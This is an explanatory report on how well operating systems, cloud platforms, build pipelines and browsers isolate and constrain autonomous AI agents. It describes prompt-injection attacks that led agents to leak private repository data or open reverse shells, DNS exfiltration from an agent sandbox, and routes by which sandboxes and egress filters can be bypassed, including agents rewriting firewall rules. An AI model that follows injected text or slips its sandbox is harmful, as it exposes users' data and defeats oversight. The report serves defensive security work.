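# Whether mainstream software infrastructure is ready to host autonomous AI agents

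## What agents need from the systems that run them

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, uses nearly the same definition, describing at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and write tests, and other agents triage email or click through booking sites.

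An agent's host is the system it runs in or acts through. The four most important kinds of host are the operating system of a laptop or server, the cloud platform on which a company rents computing and storage, the CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) pipeline that automatically builds, tests and releases software, and the web browser. Engineers designed all four for people and fixed programs. An agent resembles both in some ways, and the hosts' security assumptions fail where it differs from them.

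### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes the cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

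The model acts on the machine only through the harness, which runs with the permissions of its own process. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, a log file or a stranger's comment, becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

A programmer decides every step of a fixed script in advance, so a reviewer can list the files it writes and the servers it contacts before anyone runs it. For an agent, a reviewer can make that list only afterwards, and only if somebody kept a log. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between workflows, which send a model along predefined code paths, and agents, which direct their own process and tool use. Agents also respond differently to errors. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls coding agents "brute force tools" for finding solutions.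 A script usually stops when it is blocked, but such an agent takes the error message as more input, and if it cannot reach one package server, it may well look for another.

The comparison with a human user also fails because operating systems grant permissions generously, relying on the user's judgment. An agent often holds the permissions of the person who started it, but it works faster and may follow instructions in a bug report that a person would only read. Approval prompts are meant to restore human judgment, but the security company Invariant Labs observed in 2025 that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions. Vendors are also reducing approvals. Willison records in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which fewer steps wait for a person, the default in its Claude Code agent on several plans. A host therefore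 cannot assume that a person is checking what the agent does.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. Unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to get forbidden output from a model, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have accessed the system.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text, from which they predict the next word. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed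 into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee. Codex's prompts label each item with a role that signals how much weight it should carry, and developers train models to respect such labels. David C argues that these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not have, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

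*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that tested how often such attacks work. The researchers ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, and contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then wrote a final reply that gave the user no hint of it. Contestants succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call this an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas real attackers usually know less.

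On the other hand, real attackers can keep trying. Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts and did not level off. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 200. (They would not be quite independent, so the figure is only a guide.)

Results also vary by product. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports that attackers fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs against another agent harness. Counting partial compliance raises the share to 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the judging method.

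Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, but this is a weak reason for hosts to wait, because a low attack success rate in one host is little guide to the rate in another. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On a general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Results for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, varied widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, whereas in a graphical interface a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the graphical figure was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026)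 reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

David C advises putting more of the protection into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. These safeguards are also useful when no attacker is involved. NIST's risks include a model that does damage without being compromised, for example by meeting its goal as literally stated but in a way its user never wanted.

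### Confused deputies and ambient authority

Security engineers encountered a version of this problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

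The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which to use for a given file. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

Deputies are easy to confuse because of ambient authority, the permissions a process holds merely by running in a user's session. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". In the paper's Unix example, a program opening a file supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. The paper adds that systems built on access lists in practice track user accounts rather than individual processes. Such a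 system cannot distinguish a developer from an agent the developer started. Build pipelines have a similar weakness. GitHub's *Under the hood* acknowledges that everything in a GitHub "action" (an automated job) shares one trust domain by default, so its processes can reach one another's data and credentials.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. A compiler that receives a capability for the user's output file cannot use it to open the billing file. This remedy only partly carries over to agents. The compiler's programmers could specify which authority each operation should use, but a language model cannot reliably keep track of whose request it is acting on, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Somebody else has to limit the model's authority, preferably before the agent's loop starts. David C relays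 a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers would then get only the tools one would give a stranger. The rule is attractively simple, but applying it strictly would rule out much of what people want agents for, as the following case shows.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

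Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug described in a public issue. An issue is a report attached to a code repository, and on a public repository anyone with an account can post one. The agent can read one of the company's private repositories, run shell commands, reach the internet and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A new colleague would get roughly the same access in the first week.

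The agent still combines three things that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies as dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Each is fairly harmless without the others, since an agent that reads hostile text can't leak secrets if it has none or has no way to send them out. With all three in place, a stranger can write text that directs the agent to fetch private data and pass it on. People underestimate how easily data can get out. Willison points out that any web request can carry it, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

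Invariant Labs had demonstrated almost exactly this case a few weeks earlier in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The company's researchers set up a public repository and several private ones, then connected an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. They posted a malicious issue and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, pulled data from the private repositories, including the test user's salary and plans to move abroad, and published it in a public pull request. The server's code had no bug, and the researchers concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

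In August 2025, GitHub began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This closes a common route for stolen credentials, but a scanner of this kind cannot detect a salary written in prose because it has no pattern to match.

Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely, but that is hard for the bug-fixing agent. Its assignment is the untrusted text, its output is the pull request, and its fix may depend on code in the private repository. The host can still narrow each of the three by exposing only one folder of the repository, allowing connections to only two or three servers, and holding the pull request for inspection. Willison's warning covers only theft, but in one of the competition's scenarios the injected text directs a coding agent to plant a backdoor in the code it is repairing, which requires neither a secret nor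 an internet connection. The host therefore also needs to check what the agent writes and be able to undo it.

### Seven controls

A host that takes these problems seriously needs seven controls:

- Isolation puts the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, processes, credentials and network its commands can reach.
- An egress policy decides which outside network destinations a process may contact.
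- A per-task identity is a credential for one agent and one task, which names the agent and the person it acts for and expires when the task ends.
- Staged writes hold an agent's changes, such as a pull request, until a person or a separate program has checked them.
- Action provenance is a record, which the agent cannot alter, of which agent did what, on whose authority and in response to which input.
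- Recovery restores files, databases and cloud resources after an action that nobody wanted.
- Capacity controls keep agents that run for hours and call tools hundreds of times from overwhelming a service or running up an unlimited bill.

### Grading readiness

Most of these controls exist somewhere in some form, so asking whether a host "has" one is not very informative. NIST's request of January 2026 asked instead how mature the methods are in practice, by what technical means an agent's environment could be constrained, and what the state of use is for undoing unwanted actions. A five-step scale makes the answers comparable:

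1. Absent. The host has no such control and no practical means of building one.
2. Built by the customer. The parts exist, such as containers and firewalls, but each customer must assemble them for agents.
3. Preview. The vendor has released the control for trial, often without support for production use.
4. Generally available but optional. The vendor has fully released the control, and somebody has to switch it on.
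5. On by default. Every agent gets the control unless somebody removes it.

Safe defaults matter more than they may seem to. SQL injection attacks kept growing for years after a fix was known. According to David C, they peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to produce the better defaults and approaches that have made them rare. Users can still override a safe default. Claude Desktop, the application in Invariant Labs' demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users turn this setting off.

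The scale does not measure whether a control is enforced outside the agent's reach, which needs a separate test. One practical test is whether the control would still hold if an attacker had written every word the model produced. A sentence in the prompt forbidding the agent to open the private repository fails, however prominent it is. So does a sandbox whose settings are in a file the agent can edit. A firewall on a separate machine passes if the agent has no credentials for it. A product may pass for one tool but not cover another. Bolin explains that Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

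## Isolating agents on operating systems

Windows, macOS and Linux largely let a program use all the permissions of the user who runs it. Their designers wanted to keep people who shared a computer out of one another's files, and did much less to protect a person's files from the programs that person runs. macOS requires the user's consent before an app opens certain folders, but a program started from a terminal generally inherits any consent the user has already given the terminal.

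According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, commands that its Copilot agent runs with the sandbox off "can access the same files, networks, and credentials as your user account". On a typical developer's laptop, an unsandboxed agent can therefore read private keys for server logins, cloud access keys, tokens stored in package manager settings, and the source code of every other project, without needing administrator rights or exploiting a flaw.

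### How the isolation methods work

A program opens a file or network connection by sending a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes configure the kernel, before a command starts, to refuse some of these requests. The command's child processes inherit the limits, so they also apply to a test runner or package manager that the agent launches. The kernel enforces the limits regardless of what text the model produces.

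Linux offers three mechanisms, which sandboxes often combine. The first is namespaces, which give a process a private view of some part of the system. With a private view of the file system, the process can access only chosen folders, some of them read-only. With a private network, it has no connection unless the sandbox adds one. A small tool, bubblewrap, sets this up without administrator rights. Anthropic names it as the basis of its Linux sandbox, as does OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Bubblewrap slows programs only slightly, but it can be awkward to install. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has blocked it unless an administrator adds an exception, and inside many containers it starts only with a weaker setting.

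Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A filter can forbid a whole type of request, such as opening a certain kind of socket, but it can't check which file a request names, so it can't enforce rules about folders. Landlock can enforce them by letting an ordinary program permanently give up access to parts of the file system, for itself and any processes it starts, though it needs a fairly recent kernel. With all three mechanisms, the agent's commands still share the kernel with everything else on the machine, and a serious kernel flaw could let them escape the isolation.

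On macOS, the equivalent is Seatbelt. A sandbox maker writes a profile listing permitted operations, and the kernel blocks the rest. Seatbelt comes with macOS, so users don't need to install it, but some tools break under it. According to Anthropic, command-line programs for GitHub and Google Cloud can fail to verify secure connections, and some login flows can't open a browser.

Windows has AppContainer, which gives a process its own security identity and almost no access by default. Named "capabilities" then grant specific rights, such as internet access. Ordinary developer tools work poorly under these restrictions. According to the digest site TokenFeed, OpenAI considered AppContainer and two other Windows mechanisms for Codex and found that none met its requirements. OpenAI built its own sandbox instead. InfoQ (2026) reports that the stronger version of this sandbox creates dedicated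 local Windows accounts, runs the agent's commands under them with reduced rights, and controls their network access with firewall rules.

Containers add a separate set of installed software to the namespaces, so whatever an agent installs or breaks stays inside. They are fast, but somebody has to rebuild the project's tools in the image, and Linux containers share a kernel with their host. On a Mac or Windows laptop, that host is usually a virtual machine. The user's choice of what to put in the container matters most. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's credentials. Developers can mount any folder in Docker's sandboxes for agents unless their organization sets a policy. According to Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies*, the policy does not control which files inside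 a mounted folder the agent can read or change.

A microVM is a virtual machine with very little virtual hardware, so it starts quickly and has less code to attack. It gives the agent its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the layer that separates virtual machines using features of the processor. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services wrote for its cloud products, is the best-known program for running microVMs. A microVM still takes some time to start, uses memory, and makes sharing files with the host somewhat inconvenient. The technical notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* cite documented figures of about 100 milliseconds to start and 100 megabytes of memory for Nanvix, one microVM option on Windows and Linux. The fast start depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows.

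Running the agent on someone else's computer isolates it further from the user's own machine. Copilot users can send a session to a disposable Linux environment that GitHub hosts. At GitHub's published preview prices, an hour with four gigabytes of memory would cost about 13 cents.

The lighter isolation methods rarely slow agents enough to justify going without isolation. In May 2026, Anthropic described the overhead of its sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Compatibility problems are a bigger drawback than the lost speed.

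### One policy for three systems

To support all three desktop systems, an agent maker has to express the same limits in three unrelated ways. On 2 June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC), an open-source project that translates these limits for each system.

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) uses the source code to trace how MXC runs a command. An application supplies a file containing the command and a policy that sets which folders the command may read or write and whether it may access the network, clipboard or screen. MXC picks an isolation method suited to the machine, by default bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and a "process container" on Windows. It converts the policy into that method's rules, runs the command and returns the output.

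When MXC uses AppContainer on Windows, it creates the process in a suspended state, without the parent's environment variables, which often hold secrets. It then applies the remaining restrictions before letting the process run, so the command never runs unrestricted. On newer versions of Windows, MXC can pass the whole policy to the operating system in a single call. Where neither that call nor a file broker is available, MXC edits the access lists of the user's real files and has to undo the edits afterwards, even if there is a crash.

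The same policy gives different protection on different operating systems. The macOS method can't apply rules for individual hosts, so an application that needs them must send traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections and can refuse some. GitHub built such a proxy into Copilot. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, sandboxed programs on macOS and Linux cannot bypass it, but on Windows a program that ignores the proxy settings can connect directly and avoid the user's host rules.

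It is unclear how far MXC can be trusted. In June, its documentation warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". According to the technical notes, Microsoft removed that sentence on 6 October 2026, the day before it shipped the first stable version, without changing any isolation method at the same time. Microsoft had closed some gaps since June, such as by enforcing forbidden folders on Windows, but the microVM options remained experimental. The notes still advise treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than determined attackers, which seems about right given its short record.

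eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported the general release on Windows 11 on 9 October. Central management lagged slightly: Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for MXC containers in Intune, Microsoft's tool for administering company devices, would only come "soon".

### Defaults in Copilot, Claude Code and Codex

Copilot's local sandboxing is the most prominent use of MXC. GitHub (2026) released a trial version in June that covered only shell commands. On 7 October, it released the full version at no extra charge for Copilot's command-line tool, its desktop app and some sessions in the code editor VS Code. GitHub (2026) also extended the sandbox to local MCP and language servers where the platform supports them. The sandbox reaches step 4 on the readiness scale, since somebody still has to switch it on. That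 grade is a little generous for VS Code, because in November Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* still labelled the editor's agent sandboxing "Preview" on macOS and Linux and "Experimental" on Windows.

Of the three main coding agents, only Codex has its sandbox on from the first run with default permissions, which puts it at step 5.

| Agent | Sandbox by default | Network access inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
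|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Off | Tools from MCP servers |
| Claude Code | Off; unavailable on native Windows | Each new domain needs approval | File and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks |
| Copilot command line | Off | Internet on, local network off | Built-in file tools |
| Copilot app | Off | Internet and local network on | Built-in file tools |

The defaults also differ in what a sandboxed command can read. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user lists files to protect. Codex also allows broad read access, according to TokenFeed. Copilot's sandbox blocks access to most of the home directory but leaves internet access open. Of Willison's three dangerous ingredients, Codex and Claude Code restrict external communication, while Copilot restricts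 access to private data. Copilot's sandbox protects a developer's personal files better than the project, because commands can read the source code and send it anywhere. By default, commands can also read package-manager settings and the tokens in them.

For Git and GitHub logins, Copilot gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real one only on requests to approved destinations. A command that an attacker controls could still misuse the login while it runs, but it couldn't steal the credential. Claude Code can do the same for credentials that the user lists.

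All three products provide a way around the sandbox for commands that fail inside it. Copilot can ask the user to approve an unrestricted retry, which runs with the real secrets. Claude Code can retry in a similar way, and in its most permissive mode it does so without asking. If the sandbox cannot start, Copilot refuses to run the command, whereas Claude Code runs it unprotected by default.

Administrators can block many of these ways out of the sandbox. GitHub's enterprise settings let them require the sandbox and forbid bypasses. Anthropic's let them require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it and disable unsandboxed retries. But Anthropic gives them no way to lock several personal settings, including a developer's list of commands exempt from the sandbox. As a side effect, VS Code disables its Claude and Codex agents once an organization applies Copilot's managed settings.

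Smaller vendors mostly make isolation optional too. Cognition lets each user choose whether to use the sandbox in its Devin command-line tool unless an administrator requires it, and Snowflake describes its own sandbox as experimental in *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*.

### Windows agent accounts and workspaces

A process sandbox suits a coding agent, but an agent that clicks through ordinary applications needs a desktop. Microsoft gives such an agent its own Windows account and a separate desktop session, called an "agent workspace". According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the Copilot Actions agent runs under this account rather than the user's, so the system can distinguish the agent's work from the person's. Microsoft also promises to defend the workspace as a recognized security boundary, a firmer commitment than it made for MXC in June.

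Microsoft began releasing the workspace to members of its Windows Insider testing programme in November 2025, according to its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The workspace is off by default. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* reproduces Microsoft's instructions, which say that only an administrator can turn it on and that this turns it on for every user of the computer. Microsoft recommends doing so only after understanding the security implications.

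The separate account only partly isolates the agent from the user's data. Microsoft, quoted in Windows Central, says the agent gets read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music. Windows Latest (2025) notes that the rest of the user's profile stays off-limits unless the user grants access, which should protect credential stores and application data. But for many people, those six folders hold nearly everything they care about. The agent can also use any application installed for all users. BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* quotes the company's warning that malicious content in documents or on screen "can override agent instructions", which could lead to stolen data or installed malware.

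Microsoft has since added the same idea to MXC as "session isolation". Holmwood found that it creates a fresh Windows account for the agent, which by default cannot open the user's profile or saved secrets. The application has to share each folder with the agent's account. In June, session isolation was experimental and needed a test build of Windows, and Microsoft's first release did not support interactive desktops. The company's most complete separation, Windows 365 for Agents, moves the agent to a cloud computer and is generally available.

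On macOS and Linux, agent makers build isolation from existing operating-system features. Holmwood observed in June that no operating-system vendor had provided its own solution for isolating agent code before MXC. MXC's support for macOS and Linux comes from Microsoft, not from Apple or the Linux distributions. Any process can run under a separate user account, but someone has to create the account and arrange its access to the files.

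Android gives each app its own Linux user ID, so one app can't read another's private files unless the other shares them. An agent installed as an ordinary app is therefore sandboxed from the start. To act in other apps, it needs additional access, such as the accessibility permission, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons. A user who grants that permission lets the agent bypass much of the separation between apps.

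### Demonstrations and sandbox flaws

In July, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported on a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. 0DIN used Claude Code to show how a clean-looking GitHub repository can expose a coding agent to prompt injection, put credentials at risk and lead to a reverse shell, which lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. Inspecting a repository before opening it is therefore a poor substitute for limiting what the agent can reach.

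Claude Code's optional sandbox addresses part of this risk. Sandboxed shell commands have no direct network access, so connecting to an unfamiliar server normally requires approval. They can still read the developer's keys under the default settings, and hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox.

Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic's documentation describes two that the company has fixed in Claude Code. Before version 2.1.284, the sandbox's proxy checked a server's name but not the address it led to, so it could connect to addresses on the user's own machine. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could override a user's ban on unsandboxed retries, so a downloaded repository could loosen the sandbox meant to contain it. Some project settings can still weaken the sandbox unless the user or an administrator applies the relevant locks.

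Holmwood found code in MXC that its programmers had labelled an emergency mitigation. If an application shared a top-level folder with an agent's account, Windows extended the access to everything beneath it, which would be disastrous for a whole drive. The temporary fix discards requests to share any such folder on a fixed list, but the programmers acknowledge in comments that it does not recognize every way of naming those folders. They wanted a proper fix in Windows itself.

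### Whether existing isolation is enough

One could argue, with good reason, that none of this calls for new infrastructure, because namespaces, Seatbelt and AppContainer all predate today's agents and developers only need to switch them on. Codex, a coding agent, runs in a fairly strict sandbox by default and is still useful. An ordinary process sandbox would stop an agent's shell command from rewriting the user's startup files, and a well-configured one would also keep it away from the keys. Sandboxing slows agents so little that performance is a weak reason to leave it off by default.

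Even when switched on, a sandbox may not cover everything an agent does. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* stresses that VS Code's sandbox is neither a virtual machine nor a user-account boundary, and that it doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools. Some tools also can't run inside a sandbox. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's, and neither do most programs that connect directly to a database. A developer who needs them has to exempt them, and Anthropic warns that an exempted command runs with the user's full access. If that command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script first and so run its own code with the same access.

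Another gap is that a coding agent has to write files that other programs will later run, often outside the sandbox. The makers of the code editor Zed give the example of an agent that changes a project's build file, which then runs with full rights the next time the developer builds the project. Some editors run parts of a project automatically, without a build. Codex and Claude Code protect certain sensitive files, such as the scripts that Git runs automatically, but they can't protect the source code, because changing it is the agent's job. Zed's makers advise reviewing the changes before the code runs.

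Stronger agents may also be better at exploiting the shared kernel. Microsoft says it is planning microVMs because language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes. This concern justifies hardware isolation more when an agent runs untrusted code or handles sensitive data than when it makes small edits on a laptop.

For users who want one boundary around everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox program. This puts the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the boundary, which solves most of the coverage problem with existing technology. But the agent still needs a login to push code or change a cloud service, and the kernel on the developer's machine cannot limit what that login permits on a remote server.

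## Controlling where agents can connect

The simplest egress policy is to block all network access, which Codex does by default for sandboxed commands. But many tasks require a connection. An agent that fixes a bug may need to download a library, one that checks invoices has to query a payment system, and one that compares prices has to read whatever pages its search returns. For these tasks, the host has to permit some connections and refuse others, preferably without leaving the choice to the model.

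An egress policy limits the third ingredient in Willison's warning by making stolen data harder to send out. It can also keep an agent away from strangers' systems that it has no reason to access. This second use gets less attention, but in several of the better-documented agent failures of 2026, agents accessed such systems without any attacker being involved.

### Filtering by address, name and request

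When an agent downloads a package from a public registry, its machine first looks up the registry's name in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and receives a numeric IP address. The machine connects to that address and sets up encryption. It then sends an HTTP request containing the path of the file it wants and a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. A filter can act at any of these steps.

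Filtering by IP address is the oldest approach. The kernel or a router compares each packet's destination with a list and drops the packet if the address isn't allowed. This is fast and works for every kind of traffic, but addresses don't correspond one-to-one with the services people want to permit. Thousands of unrelated sites can share one address, and a large service uses many. In *Now available*, Batista (2025) describes the second problem at Depot, a company that rents out runners for GitHub jobs. Looking up GitHub's API twice in a row returned two different addresses, so a filter that had approved the first would block the second. Depot fixes this by looking up each permitted name itself and writing the answer into the runner's local list of names, so that programs and the filter use the same address.

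A DNS filter works on domain names instead and refuses to look up any that aren't on the approved list. It is easy to set up and read, but a program that already has an IP address can connect without a lookup, so the host also has to block direct connections to unapproved addresses.

DNS can itself carry data out. When the local DNS server doesn't have the address for a name, it passes the query along until the query reaches a server that the name's owner controls, and the name can contain data. In March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust published an advisory about this in AgentCore, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for running agents. AgentCore's tool for running agent-written code still allowed lookups of public names under its "sandbox" network setting, and the researchers showed that code inside could use them to exchange data with an outside server. AWS treated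 the behaviour as intended, clarified its documentation and advised customers who need full isolation to run the tool in their own private network. Those customers therefore have to set up isolation that many would have assumed, from the name "sandbox", they already had.

The most precise filters read the HTTP request itself, which is called Layer 7, or application-layer, filtering. A Layer 7 filter is usually a proxy, and it could let an agent download files from a registry but not upload any, or read only one part of a site. Since most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt it first. The proxy presents its own certificate in place of the site's, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the site. Somebody has to install that certificate on the agent's machine, and some programs reject it. The proxy also handles every password and token in the traffic, so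 it needs strong protection. Without decryption, a proxy can usually read only the server name that a program sends when it connects, and a hostile program can send a false one.

### Where the filter runs

The location of the filter matters at least as much as its precision. The weakest place is inside one of the agent's tools, such as the function it calls to fetch web pages. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, points out that such a rule helps only when a call uses that function. A shell command, or a helper library that opens its own connection, bypasses the rule.

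Filtering in the kernel of the agent's machine covers all of these programs, but only if the agent doesn't control the kernel. Depot filters this way. When a runner starts, Depot's software adds rules to the Linux packet filter that apply the customer's list of forbidden addresses first, then the permitted ones, then a default for everything else. Batista acknowledges that any process with root access (full administrator rights) can change these rules, and advises customers not to give untrusted processes more privileges than they need.

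That advice is sensible but hard to follow in a build pipeline. Build jobs often install system software or assemble containers, both of which commonly require root, so an agent working in such a job may well have root too. If it does, Depot's filter would not hold against an attacker who controls all of the model's output, because the attacker could have the agent rewrite the filter's rules. The filter still stops malicious code that lacks root or isn't written to look for the filter, which probably covers a fair number of attacks on software packages.

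A firewall outside the virtual machine is much stronger than one inside it. A process with root access inside the machine can control its kernel, but the traffic still has to pass through a separate system to reach the internet. To change the firewall's rules, an attacker would have to break out of the virtual machine or obtain a credential for the firewall's settings. An agent should therefore never hold an administrator's token for the account that manages its firewall.

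### GitHub's runners

GitHub's hosted runners, the virtual machines it supplies for CI/CD jobs, "currently allow unrestricted outbound network access", according to GitHub's 2026 security roadmap. An agent working in one of these jobs can therefore connect anywhere on the internet, which makes it easy to send data out and install packages from any source. The roadmap describes a pattern in recent attacks on build pipelines, in which compromised code collects credentials with excessive permissions and sends them out over the open network.

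GitHub plans to add a Layer 7 firewall outside the runner's virtual machine. According to the roadmap, an attacker who gains root inside the runner will not be able to change the firewall. An organization will be able to set which domains and address ranges its jobs may contact, which HTTP methods they may use, and what encryption they must use.

The firewall will have two modes. In monitor mode, it lets traffic through and records each request, along with the workflow, job, step and command that caused it. In enforce mode, it blocks everything the policy doesn't permit. GitHub expects customers to monitor first, use the records to write a list of permitted destinations, and then switch to enforcement. To link a request to a command, the firewall presumably needs information from inside the runner, since it can't detect from outside which process opened a connection. If so, an attacker with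 root might be able to falsify that link, but not the recorded destination.

The firewall's public preview does not appear to have arrived by early December 2026, but GitHub's target window stays open until late in the month. GitHub (2026) did release a preview of another item from the roadmap on 14 October: lockfiles, which tie a workflow to the exact versions of the components that somebody reviewed. Lockfiles make it less likely that hostile code gets into a job, but they do nothing to limit where the code can connect once it is running. (GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a separate product for running agents in pipelines, has a firewall of its own.)

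Customers who don't want to wait can use Azure private networking, which GitHub made generally available in April 2024. GitHub still supplies and manages the runner, but places it inside the customer's own virtual network on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Any firewall rules the customer has set for that network automatically apply to the runner. The network is a sound place to enforce them, and the technology is not new. GitHub said the feature was partly meant to reduce the risk of data theft. But the customer needs a paid GitHub plan, an Azure network and someone who can write and maintain the rules. This is step 2 on the readiness scale, built by the customer.

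A company can also host its own runners behind its firewall. Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* describes such a design from November 2026, which uses Azure's container management service. It warns that a runner with access to private systems becomes part of the security boundary. A large company with a network team can manage this, but it is a lot of work for a small open-source project that only wants an agent to sort its bug reports.

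Renting runners from another company is easier. Depot's runners can connect anywhere by default, but customers can restrict them on a settings page. *Protecting Your Workloads with Egress Filtering* (Chase) describes a similar feature at Namespace, another runner company. Customers list the domains that their Linux runners and development machines may reach, and a dashboard shows which requests the filter allowed and denied. Namespace built the feature after an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used code library, and published versions that downloaded more malicious software during installation. With an egress filter, the compromised package could still have run, but it could not have downloaded that software or reported back to the attacker. Both companies' filters are at step 4 because they are fully released but customers have to switch them on.

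Like GitHub, Namespace advises customers to observe their traffic before blocking any of it. Chase expects the resulting list of allowed domains to be short and stable in most cases, because a runner usually needs only a source code host, a package registry or two, and the services the job calls. This seems right for a fixed build, which contacts much the same servers every time. It is less clear for an agent, which may need documentation from a site it never visited during the trial period. If the list is too strict, people will be tempted to switch the filter off, and if they add a domain each time something fails, the list will gradually stop restricting the agent. Allowlists therefore suit agents with narrow jobs and are nearly useless for agents whose job is to browse the web.

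### An invoice agent in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft is adding egress rules to Foundry, its cloud service for building and running agents. Imam demonstrates them with an agent that looks up vendors and checks payment records, so it needs to contact a finance service and a vendor service. The customer writes a policy that allows both hosts and denies all others by default, then attaches the policy to the agent's definition in Foundry rather than to its code. A reviewer can then read the list of allowed destinations without studying every library the agent uses.

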